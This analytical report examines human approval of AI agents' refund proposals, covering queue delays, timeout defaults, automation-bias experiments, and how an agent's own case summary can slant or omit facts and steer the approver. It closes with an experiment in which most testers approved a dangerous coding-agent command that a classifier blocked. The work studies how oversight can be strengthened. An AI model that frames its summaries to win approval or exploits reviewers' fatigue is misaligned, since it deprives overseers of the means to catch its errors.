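As the queue grows, each minute the reviewer spends on a case delays more people, so she lets more outputs through unexamined and spends less time on those she does examine. In one example, risky outputs become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the cutoff for examining an output from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer lets more risky work through unexamined just when there is more of it. This result comes from a model, and a firm can counteract the effect by adding staff when risky cases become more common.

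Evidence from patent offices suggests that the effect is large in practice. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Comments on Examination Time Goals*, followed individual US patent examiners, who get 10% to 15% less time per application with each promotion. As an examiner's time fell by roughly half over a career, the share of applications granted rose by about 19 percentage points, or 27%. Growing experience doesn't seem to explain this, because examiners granted fewer patents the longer they stayed at one grade. After a promotion, they also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take a lot of time to prepare. Frakes and Wasserman caution that promotion is hard to separate from experience.

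The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who finds no fault has to grant it. An approver reviewing an agent's recommendation to refund is in much the same position, although her review takes 4 minutes on average and an examination takes 19 hours. She needs a reason to say no, and finding one takes time.

Time pressure also makes people rely more on a machine's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, the weight people gave to AI advice rose modestly, from 0.48 to 0.54, when they had to hurry. Over the longer term, rushed work may become the normal standard. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, which models a lending center at a British bank, found that temporary staff shortages could permanently lower the quality of service.

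### Shortening the wait

Pooling approvers is the remedy with the fewest drawbacks. If the retailer's three approvers each had a separate queue, perhaps for electronics, clothing and furniture, the mean wait at 40 requests an hour would be 32 minutes. With a shared queue it is about 10 minutes. However, pooling requires every approver to be able to judge every kind of case, and a generalist may take longer than a specialist to review a claim for a faulty espresso machine. If pooling lengthened the average review from 4 minutes to 4.5, all three approvers would be fully busy and the advantage would disappear.

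Giving some customers priority makes others wait longer. Suppose that at 14 requests an hour the most urgent quarter go to the front. They wait about 5 minutes, everyone else waits 73, and the average is still 56. The average falls only if the approver can tell which cases will be quick and does those first. It makes more sense to prioritize the customers whom waiting harms most, such as someone who needs the money to replace a broken fridge, than to sort by amount. The firm loses nothing while a large refund waits, because it hasn't paid yet. Requests that have waited too long must also move to the front, or low-priority ones may never be reached.

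A firm can also limit how much work it sends to each approver. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking the age of the queue. When the load exceeds the maximum, the firm should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Slowing the system protects scrutiny but makes customers wait longer. A retailer can also raise the approval threshold while the queue is long, since the break-even amount rises with the cost of delay, but it should not announce that it does this.

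To give the customer something immediately, the retailer could issue $420 in provisional store credit when the request joins the queue, then convert it to cash on approval or cancel it on rejection. With a 50% catch rate, the approver rejects one bad request a day. If half of these customers spend the credit before the rejection, the loss averages $126 a day, as in the earlier store-credit example. That is about $1.30 for each of the 98 customers with valid requests, which seems worth spending to spare them a night's wait but not an 8-minute one.

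The credit must stay provisional where the customer is entitled to cash. *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* (Morehouse, 2026) describes a new California law, AB 578, that requires food-delivery platforms to refund the full amount to the original payment method.

The calculation also assumes that quick credit doesn't attract more cheats. Dao Insights reports that Chinese shopping platforms began promoting refunds without returns in 2021 and dropped them four years later, after a growing number of customers abused them. A merchant quoted in KrASIA's *China's e-commerce industry pushes back on no-return refunds* said that such requests came to around 5% of her sales on Pinduoduo, where the platform refunded buyers immediately. She got fewer requests on Taobao, where she sold the same products. Customers who received these refunds kept the money and the goods, so a credit that the retailer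 can cancel should attract less abuse, but probably some.

### When the time runs out

Most designs for controlling agents reject or hold an action when nobody answers in time. In Besanson's example, the system cancels a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager responds within 600 seconds. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a technical specification, recommends rejection when a human approval times out, and forbids approving deferred actions by default. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the firm choose between ending the action and continuing to hold it. Besanson argues against approving by default because it would turn off the human check whenever staff were overloaded.

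For refunds, however, approval is the cheaper default when a request times out. Paying an average large refund without review costs the retailer $8.40 in expected losses. Rejecting it without review costs an expected $49, because 98% of these requests are valid and each wrongful refusal loses $50 in business. With these numbers, approval remains cheaper until about 11% of the requests that time out are bad. If the retailer copied the 600-second limit, about 12 of its 100 large requests would time out on an ordinary day. With a one-hour limit, almost none would, except during surges or at night.

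Besanson's objection still matters because dishonest customers can take advantage of the rule. If they learned that the retailer pays unread claims when it is busy, they would send claims in the week after Christmas, and the share of bad requests among those that time out could easily exceed 11%. Approval by default is therefore safest when the evidence doesn't depend on the customer's word, such as when the warehouse has already inspected the returned goods. Other requests should go to a second approver and then stay on hold, with a message to the customer. Holding a refund is much better than rejecting it because the customer doesn't have to start again.

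### California's 15-minute rule

A new California law, AB 1609, limits how long customers wait to reach a person. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to customers who live in California (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). During regular business hours, these businesses must let customers ask for a human customer service agent, and must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day.

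The 15 minutes start when the customer asks for a person, not when an AI agent sends a refund for approval, so a refund can sit in the queue all weekend without breaking this rule if the customer never asks. If she does ask, the business can comply by connecting her to an employee who tells her that the refund is still pending, because the statute doesn't require that employee to have the power to approve it. An approver who never deals with customers probably doesn't count as a customer service agent, because the definition refers to people who provide "direct" service or support.

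A second provision comes closer. Once a person has answered, the business must try to keep each hold or wait to 15 minutes, and all holds, waits and "escalation queues" combined to an hour. These limits apply if an employee asks the customer to stay on the line while a manager considers the $420 refund. It is less clear whether they apply if the employee promises an answer by email and ends the call. The provision seems to be about live contact, but the statute doesn't define an escalation queue, so a prosecutor could argue that the customer is still waiting in one.

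Enforcement is fairly mild. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A business meets the good-faith standard if it follows commercially reasonable practices designed to comply, and the law excuses delays caused by emergencies or unforeseen events outside its control. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that legislators had earlier considered a five-minute limit. Reason Foundation objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that this was too rigid. The final law lets businesses offer appointments, so they can handle a surge without keeping enough staff for the busiest hour of the year.

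## Why approvers defer to the agent's proposal

Even an approver with an empty queue may approve the espresso machine refund without checking, because the agent has already recommended it. This kind of automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice when better information is available (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission).

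The approver makes an error of commission if she accepts the agent's claim that the customer reported the fault on day 26, when the email is about a coffee grinder. She makes an error of omission if she misses the customer's two suspicious refunds last month because the agent didn't mention them and she didn't look.

### Experiments in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always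 right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, and almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. They did this even though they underrated the aid, believing on average that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. A firm that looked only at overall accuracy would see this improvement but not how often people failed when the machine did.

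A related problem is complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. An approver who stops opening customers' emails is complacent, and the bad refunds she then approves are errors of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the research on both, which earlier work had mostly kept separate, and explained both in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as the joystick did here. This is a good reason not to make an approver answer live chats while she reviews refunds.

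### Professionals with AI advice

Recent experiments with doctors are closer to refund approval, because a professional has to decide whether to accept what an AI has produced. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One described a child's dangerous complication of diabetes as a stomach bug.

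According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient portal messages missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician caught all four errors. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) adds that the physicians caught missing information about as often as false statements, between a quarter and a third of the time.

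An approver who did equally well would have a catch rate of roughly 33%. Reviewing the retailer's large refunds would then pay for itself, because the break-even catch rate is 24%. If the approver also wrongly refused 2% of valid requests, the break-even rate would rise to 35% and the reviews would no longer pay for themselves. This is only a rough guide, because the study was small and the physicians might have made some of the same mistakes if they had written the replies themselves.

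Experience reduces deference to wrong suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

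The best recent evidence on language models is a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the 2025 trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group with error-free advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, against 90% for the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 points.

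The trial and the mammogram study both compare results with wrong advice to results with correct advice, so part of the gap comes from losing useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the baseline. This suggests that bad advice also does harm directly.

In all these experiments, errors were much more common than the retailer's 2%, and people may miss an even larger share when errors are rare. The retailer's approver also sees 100 proposals a day, and most trials don't account for how people change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance did so.

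### What happens at the refund gate

Approvers defer partly because they see the agent's recommendation, such as a $420 refund, before they have formed their own view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, which found that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before making their own.

If she does check, she now has a conclusion to confirm. She searches for the unanswered email, finds one dated day 26 and stops there because she expected that date. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. Further checking doesn't necessarily correct it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people investigate an AI's answers online, and the participants became more confident in the answers even when they were wrong.

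Approving a proposal takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a reason and perhaps dealing with an angry customer afterwards. If the approver has only a vague doubt, she may hesitate, but she has no specific reason to write down.

The risk of blame also encourages the approver to defer. She can point to the agent's recommendation if she approves a bad refund, but the mistake is hers alone if she rejects a valid one against its advice. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. But they reported this after the flights, so some may have been excusing errors they had already made.

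It is unclear how much each of these pressures matters in real refund approvals. The difference in effort between approving and rejecting is probably the easiest for a firm to change. It could require a short reason for approvals too, or let approvers refer doubtful cases to a colleague with one click. The one-click referral seems more promising, because approvers who must give a reason every time may soon start pasting the same sentence.

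### Is it rational to defer?

An approver could reply that deferring is sensible, since the agent's proposals are right 98% of the time and she would struggle to do better. Measured by accuracy, she has a point. If she always approves, 98% of her decisions are correct. If she checks, she catches a share d of the bad requests but wrongly refuses a share f of the valid ones. Checking makes her more accurate only if

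0.02 × d > 0.98 × f

The approver must therefore be more than 49 times as likely to reject a bad request as a valid one. If she rejects half of the bad requests, she can reject only about 1% of the valid ones.

However, the two mistakes have different costs. Paying a bad request costs the retailer $420 on average in the top band, while a wrongful refusal costs it $50 in lost business. For the 100 large requests a day, the results are:

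| Approver | Correct decisions | Bad refunds paid | Cost of wrongful refusals | Cost of reviews | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | $840 | $0 | $0 | $840 |
| Reads each case for 4 minutes, then always approves | 98% | $840 | $0 | $200 | $1,040 |
| Catches half of bad requests, refuses 2% of valid ones | 97% | $420 | $98 | $200 | $718 |

The approver who rejects some requests makes more mistakes than the one who always approves, but costs the retailer $322 less a day. A manager who scores approvers by how often they are right would therefore reward the one who costs the retailer more.

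The 98% chance that a request is valid also applies only before anyone has looked at the evidence. As with requests that time out, rejecting costs less than approving once the chance that a request is bad passes about 11%. A clue raises that chance from 2% to 11% if it is about six times as common in bad requests as in valid ones, and an email about the wrong product is much stronger evidence than that.

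Deference makes sense when the approver cannot learn anything that the agent didn't know. In another study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four hard questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as contract law and medicine. On their own, they got 55% right, little better than guessing. After questioning a language model whose own answers were 75% correct, they got 71% right, slightly less than if they had always accepted its answers.

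Skitka's students, in contrast, had perfectly accurate gauges and could have avoided most of their errors by looking at them. Both situations arise with refund requests. If a customer says that a parcel never arrived and the courier's record shows only that it was delivered, the approver may know no more than the agent, and her opinion adds little. In the case of the espresso machine, she can open the email. A firm should therefore send her requests that she can investigate, or give her a way to investigate them, such as a phone number for the courier.

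Approvers also defer because checking takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as it gets harder to check an AI's output independently. This is reasonable up to a point, since some refunds are too small to justify a four-minute check. But the retailer might cut that check to one minute by having the original email open beside the proposal.

An agent that is right on 98% of requests overall can still be less reliable on some than on others. A customer who has worked out how to mislead it may send a series of claims that it nearly always gets wrong, and an approver who relies on the average will approve all of them.

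Deferring can also be rational for the approver but bad for the firm. She does the work of checking and may have to face the customer, but the retailer loses the $420. She also rarely hears about her wrong approvals, so the agent will seem more reliable to her than it is.

If the approver always defers, the retailer pays the same refunds as it would without her. If she approves each case after ten seconds instead of reading it, she costs only about $8 a day, but customers still have to wait for her. Her presence might deter some cheats until they find out she doesn't check. But it could make matters worse if managers feel safe enough to give the agent riskier cases or cancel an audit.

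### Accountability and training

Evidence is mixed on whether making approvers answer for their decisions reduces deference. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments.

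Logging an approver's name may therefore do little by itself. Knowing who made a decision helps, but the approver has to believe that someone will check how she made it. Asking her afterwards is unreliable, because some pilots in the same study "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had not been there, and an approver could just as sincerely remember reading an email she never opened.

Financial incentives have not clearly improved accuracy either. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus, but this had no significant effect on accuracy. The test was weak because the bonus depended on whether an AI improved when it imitated the participant's way of questioning, rather than on the participant's own answers. A retailer that pays approvers for catching bad refunds should expect a stronger response, including more refusals of valid refunds.

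Some evidence suggests that training reduces deference. In a second experiment, Skitka divided 144 students, working alone or in pairs, into three groups. The first group learned that they could check the aid's advice, the second that they must check it, and the third learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. The aid gave six wrong instructions, of which the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively. Only the training about automation bias produced a significant improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no effect, and neither did working with a partner.

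If the retailer's approver improved by the same proportion, her catch rate would rise from 50% to about 66%, which would save $137 a day. That may be too much to expect from a briefing. The students flew straight after their training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, and they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training also did not reduce errors of omission, so an approver who has learned to question the agent's proposals may still not look for what they leave out.

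The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken a 20-hour course in using AI, including how to evaluate its output, but wrong advice still made their diagnoses worse. The trial had no untrained group, so it didn't test whether the course helped, but the result shows that a firm should not treat a completed course as proof that its approvers will catch errors.

### Asking for the approver's judgment first

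Hiding the agent's proposal until the approver has made her own decision may not stop it from swaying her. In Recchia and colleagues' question-answering study, all 192 participants chose an answer and stated their confidence before they contacted an AI model. Afterwards, the average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. The odds they gave to its answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when the model was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

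Participants were therefore somewhat better at resisting wrong answers, but they were still misled even after committing to a view. Committing first may have helped a little, though we can't tell from this study because all participants gave their own answer before seeing the model's.

The same researchers also showed half the participants an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. These participants moved less toward the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The model was wrong on one question in four, whereas only 2 in every 100 requests at the retailer are bad. Showing approvers an argument against every refund there could easily do more harm through wrongful refusals than good by catching bad requests.

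Judging first also takes time. If the approver had to work from the original records and her reviews took 6 minutes instead of 4, the retailer would spend another $100 a day. Her catch rate would have to rise by 12 percentage points to cover that cost. At 10 requests an hour she would also be fully busy, so the retailer would have to hire another approver. Having her judge first on a random fifth of requests would be more manageable. Her average review would take 4.4 minutes, and the mean wait would rise from 8 minutes to about 12.

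Even requiring an approver to enter her own judgment before she sees the agent's recommendation could become a formality. If she knows that almost every request is valid, she can enter "approve" without reading anything and be right 98% of the time. A factual question would be harder to answer without reading. For example, she might have to enter which product the customer's email was about before the recommendation appears. She would then have to open the email, where she would see the coffee grinder. But this works only if the firm knows in advance which fact to ask about, and a dishonest customer may have lied about a different one.

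## How the agent's case summary shapes the decision

Approvers learn most of what they know about a request from the case summary, because whole conversations take too long to read. Suppose a chat about a large refund at the retailer runs to 1,500 words and its summary to 120. At 250 words a minute, the summary takes about 30 seconds to read, but the chat takes six minutes, which is two minutes longer than the whole review is supposed to take.

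Amazon's contact-center software now writes summaries of this kind. AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides AI-powered case summaries* (2025) describes how an employee can summarize a case with one click, even if it spans several conversations, tasks and teams. The summary covers the issue's background, the actions taken and the next steps. Administrators can change the prompt to suit their firm.

AWS presents the feature as a way to resolve cases faster and save employees paperwork, which is different from helping someone decide whether to pay. An employee who takes over a case mainly needs to know what to do next, while an approver needs to know how good the evidence is and what is missing. A firm that uses such summaries for approvals should probably prompt the model to include the quality of the evidence and any gaps.

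### How an accurate summary can mislead

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The agent might leave out the customer's two earlier claims, or put her six years of orders at the top and the missing photo at the bottom, where a hurried reader may miss it. Framing matters too, since the agent could describe the late espresso machine return as "longtime customer let down by a faulty machine" or as "customer requests refund 11 days after the deadline".

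An agent can also make a customer's statement sound more certain than it was. If a customer writes "maybe it's the pump?" and the summary reads "pump failure", the agent has turned a guess into a diagnosis. For refunds, this matters most when the agent restates a customer's claim as a fact. "Item arrived damaged" may well be true, but nobody at the retailer has seen the item.

Medical notes show how a summary can present a claim as an established fact. Fox and colleagues tested three AI "scribes", products that write up consultations between doctors and patients. Two of them documented a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, because they recorded what the patient reported as something the doctor had observed. Clinicians make this kind of mistake too. One set of reference notes they wrote recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. Having an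 employee write the refund summaries would therefore not solve the problem.

### What framing does to readers

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had language models summarize news interviews and Amazon product reviews. Another model labeled each original and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12% of cases, the summary drew noticeably more on the beginning of the text than on the middle.

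An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), includes a mixed review of a Samsung tablet. The owner found it fun, light, attractive and sometimes very fast, but was returning it because it had too little storage. Every sentence in GPT-3.5-turbo's summary was accurate, but it kept the complaints and dropped much of the praise, and the label changed from neutral to negative.

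The 26% figure is probably too high. In replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that the labeling model matched human ratings on 92% of a test set of reviews. If it mislabeled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries independently, the labels would differ in about 15% of cases even if no summary changed the tone. The study also didn't compare the summarizing models with human summarizers. Most of those models were small and are now old, although two newer ones changed the label more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

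UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. Of those who read summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. But the researchers had picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the review's tone, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, only about 1% to 2% of review summaries went from negative to positive. The gap of 32 percentage points therefore shows how much a bad summary can influence readers, rather than the effect of a typical one.

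This experiment applies to refunds better than most do, because an approver who reads only the summary is in the same position as the participants. She has more at stake than someone imagining a purchase, and she can open the original if she becomes suspicious, but a summary with the wrong slant may keep her from becoming suspicious.

### Where the summary appears

Showing people the original as well as the summary helps, but the order matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as a purchase for a friend. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each.

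On average, the summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its direction when they read it before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either order, and when the two disagreed, people leaned toward the reviews. Participants also misjudged what had influenced them in about 28% of cases, ranking the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved them more.

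For refunds, this suggests putting the order record and the customer's own words above the summary. But the participants had to go through both sources, while an approver can stop after the first. If she approves after reading only the summary, she won't see anything in the originals that could have corrected her impression of the case.

Negative summaries influenced people much more than positive ones. When people read the summaries first, negative ones moved attitudes by about 1.5 points and positive ones by about 0.3. This may be partly because the descriptions had already made people like the products. Most summaries in a refund queue support approval, so they may sway approvers less than the averages suggest. But a summary that hints at fraud could badly harm an honest customer. The edited summaries were more one-sided than Amazon's usual ones, so all of these effects may be smaller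 in practice.

### Summaries written for one side

The role a model is given also affects its summary. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models write 1,600 summaries of 200 Swiss court decisions, as a judge, as a lawyer for one side or with no role. For the defense attorney role, for instance, they prompted the models for arguments that supported the client and replies to likely counterarguments.

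The summaries written for defense attorneys and for lawyers in private disputes left out more of the facts than the neutral ones did. One of the models, OpenAI's o1, wrote about twice as much for defense attorneys as it did with no role, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases and judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries.

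The choice of facts explains little of this slant. Defense summaries included favorable facts only 1 to 4 percentage points more often than unfavorable ones, and summaries written without an assigned role had a slightly larger gap. Most of the slant probably came from emphasis and argument, which the prompts called for. An approver who checked every fact in such a summary could find them all correct and still form a one-sided view.

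A refund agent has no client, but a firm can accidentally make it an advocate with a prompt such as "explain why this refund should be approved". A prompt such as "list the evidence for and against the claim, and where each item comes from" is closer to the judge's prompt. Even then, the agent's task is harder than that of the models in the study, because the parties accepted or proved the facts in a court decision, whereas a refund chat is full of unchecked claims.

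### Why missing facts are hard to catch

An approver can check a statement in the summary by looking for its source, but she has nothing to look up when something is left out. If the summary doesn't mention a photo, she has to think to ask whether there is one. Cho and colleagues recommend checking a summary for omissions before passing it to the next stage of an automated process. The obvious way to do this cheaply is to use a second model.

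Fox and colleagues found that models are bad at noticing missing facts. They built 500 pairs of medical notes, each with one sound note and one that had a single fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of a model judge read each note alongside the transcript of the consultation. When a fact had been added or altered, the judges rated the flawed note below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages showed no such gap between missing facts and other errors.

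Rewording the judge's instructions or taking several votes made little difference. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note worked better. One such method flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of sound ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both performed poorly when the note still mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

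Suppose that 5 of the retailer's 100 large-refund summaries each day omit something important. The more cautious method would flag about one of them, along with two or three sound summaries. Checking so few flags takes little work, so the method is worth using, but it would miss the other four faulty summaries. Today's best models may catch more, because the eight judges all came from one model family and answered without reasoning first, and a judge from a second family did somewhat better.

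### The agent writes the evidence for its own proposal

Even a complete summary has a more basic weakness, because the agent that proposes a refund or concession also writes the case for approving it. The agent has already passed every bad request that reaches the approver, often because it accepted the customer's story. It then retells that story, perhaps more clearly than the customer did. The customer may therefore persuade the approver through the agent's summary, without ever dealing with her.

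Having one party propose a payment and another check it gives little protection if the checker knows only what the proposer tells her. She can catch a bad request only if something she reads makes her doubt it. If she reads only the summary, and it gives her reason for doubt in 20% of bad requests, she will catch at most 20% of them, however carefully she reads. That is below the break-even rate of about 24%.

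Product reviews offer some evidence that AI summaries can amplify the views of people with an interest in the outcome. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's summaries overrepresent fake reviews, because the software looks for common themes and fake reviews resemble one another. Another version of their paper, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, reports that sellers who manipulated reviews got more positive summaries than other sellers with similar ratings, and that their sales ranks improved more after Amazon introduced the summaries.

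A refund request comes from only one customer, so the same mechanism may not apply. But if a customer repeats "it arrived smashed" in every message and admits only once that she has no photo, the summary may be more likely to include the repeated phrase and leave out the admission. There seems to be no published test of this with refund agents, though a firm could easily run one.

### One request in two summaries

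Suppose another customer asks for $420 back because her espresso machine arrived damaged, and the agent proposes a full refund. The agent's summary of this same request might begin "item arrived damaged" or "customer says item arrived damaged; no photo; third claim in 60 days".

An approver who reads the first version has no reason to think the request is riskier than usual. If the request has a 2% chance of being bad, approving it has an expected cost of $8.40, and she should approve it.

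To see what the second version adds, assume that 80% of bad requests and 40% of valid ones come without a photo. Assume also that 20% of bad requests, but only 2% of valid ones, are a customer's third claim in 60 days. The missing photo doubles the odds that the request is bad, and the third claim multiplies them by ten. If the two signals are independent, the odds rise from 2:98 to 40:98, a probability of about 29%. The expected cost is $122 for approving now and about $36 for rejecting. Asking for a photo is better than either, since it adds only a second $2 review and some delay.

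The second version can mislead too. "No photo" could mean that the customer refused to send one or that the agent never asked. Three claims look suspicious from someone who has placed four orders, but not from someone who has placed 40, especially if the warehouse found both earlier items broken. People reacted strongly to negative summaries in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so an approver might well refuse this customer wrongly. Adding "agent did not ask for photo; 40 orders; both earlier faults confirmed" should prevent that and would take only a few seconds to read.

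### Improving what the approver reads

The retailer could improve or add to the summary in several ways. The reading times below are estimates. In the top band, each percentage point added to the catch rate saves $8.40 a day, so a remedy pays for itself if it costs no more than that per point gained.

| Remedy | Extra time per request | Daily cost | Rise in catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fields from the order record | 15 seconds | $12.50 | 1.5 points |
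| Quoted lines from the conversation | 20 seconds | $17 | 2 points |
| A short case against approval | 30 seconds | $25 | 3 points |
| A second summary by a separate model | 45 seconds | $37.50 | 4.5 points |
| Full transcript for a random tenth of requests | 36 seconds on average | $30 | 3.6 points |
| Full transcript for every request | 6 minutes | $300 | 36 points |

These figures don't include delay or wrongful refusals. The first five remedies together would lengthen the average review from 4 minutes to about 6.4, so one approver could no longer keep up with 10 requests an hour.

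Fields from the order record seem to give the most benefit for the effort. The firm's own software fills in the delivery date, the number of orders, earlier claims, the result of any warehouse inspection and whether there is a photo on file, so a persuasive customer can't influence them and the agent can't reword them. An approver can also see some omissions, such as an empty box marked "photo". But the fields can't show whether the machine was damaged, and the retailer has to choose them in advance.

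Quoting the customer helps an approver distinguish what the customer claims from what the firm knows. Wang and colleagues suggest linking each claim in a summary to the review that supports it, and a refund summary could link its claims to the customer's messages in the same way. But the agent chooses the quotes, so it could include "there's a crack down the side" and leave out a later message in which the customer mentions dropping the box. Always showing the customer's first message in full would reduce this risk a little, because she wrote it before the agent's questions could influence her.

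Requiring the agent to argue against approval forces it to look for problems, but could also lead to more wrongful refusals. If these rose from 2% to 4% of valid requests, the retailer would lose another $98 a day, which would cancel out a gain of almost 12 percentage points in the catch rate. It seems safer for the agent to list what nobody has verified than to make an argument.

The wording of the agent's case summary needs testing. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. Some saw AI advice by default, some had to click for it, some got advice that encouraged them to reflect, and some got none. The advice could reduce common biases, but how well it worked depended on how it was designed and which bias was involved.

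Telling the agent to be fair probably won't achieve much. In one test, Alessa and colleagues told a model not to omit anything or change the tone. The share of summaries with a changed tone rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for product reviews and fell only from 21.9% to 21.0% for news interviews. Making the model less likely to choose negative words reduced the share for product reviews to 13.6%, but far more summaries then concentrated on the beginning of the text.

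A separate model could write the summary from the transcript and order record without seeing the agent's proposal, so the summary would not be written to justify it. That model would still read the customer's messages and might also treat false claims in them as true, particularly if it were the agent's underlying model with a different prompt. Replacing the agent's summary with this one would be better than giving the approver both to compare, because it would add no reading time.

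Reading a random tenth of transcripts catches few extra bad requests. Suppose a full read raises the catch rate from 50% to 80% for the requests that get one. The overall rate then rises only to 53%, which saves about $25 a day but costs $30. The retailer could save more for the same spending by choosing requests with warning signs in the order record, such as a third claim in 60 days. But reads chosen this way wouldn't show how often an ordinary summary leaves out something that would have changed the decision, so it makes sense to keep at least a few reads random.

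## How scrutiny falls as approvals pile up

A better case summary helps only if the approver still reads it carefully at the end of the day. The retailer's approver sees about 2,000 large refunds a month, nearly all of them valid. No one seems to have published a measurement of how this affects people who approve refunds. The best evidence comes from software development, where AI agents that write code repeatedly stop to ask for permission.

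### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a classifier would take over most of these approvals. The classifier is a model that checks each command and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment that compares the classifier with people.

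A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not why. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

The command was rejected by 143 testers, or 13.6%. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

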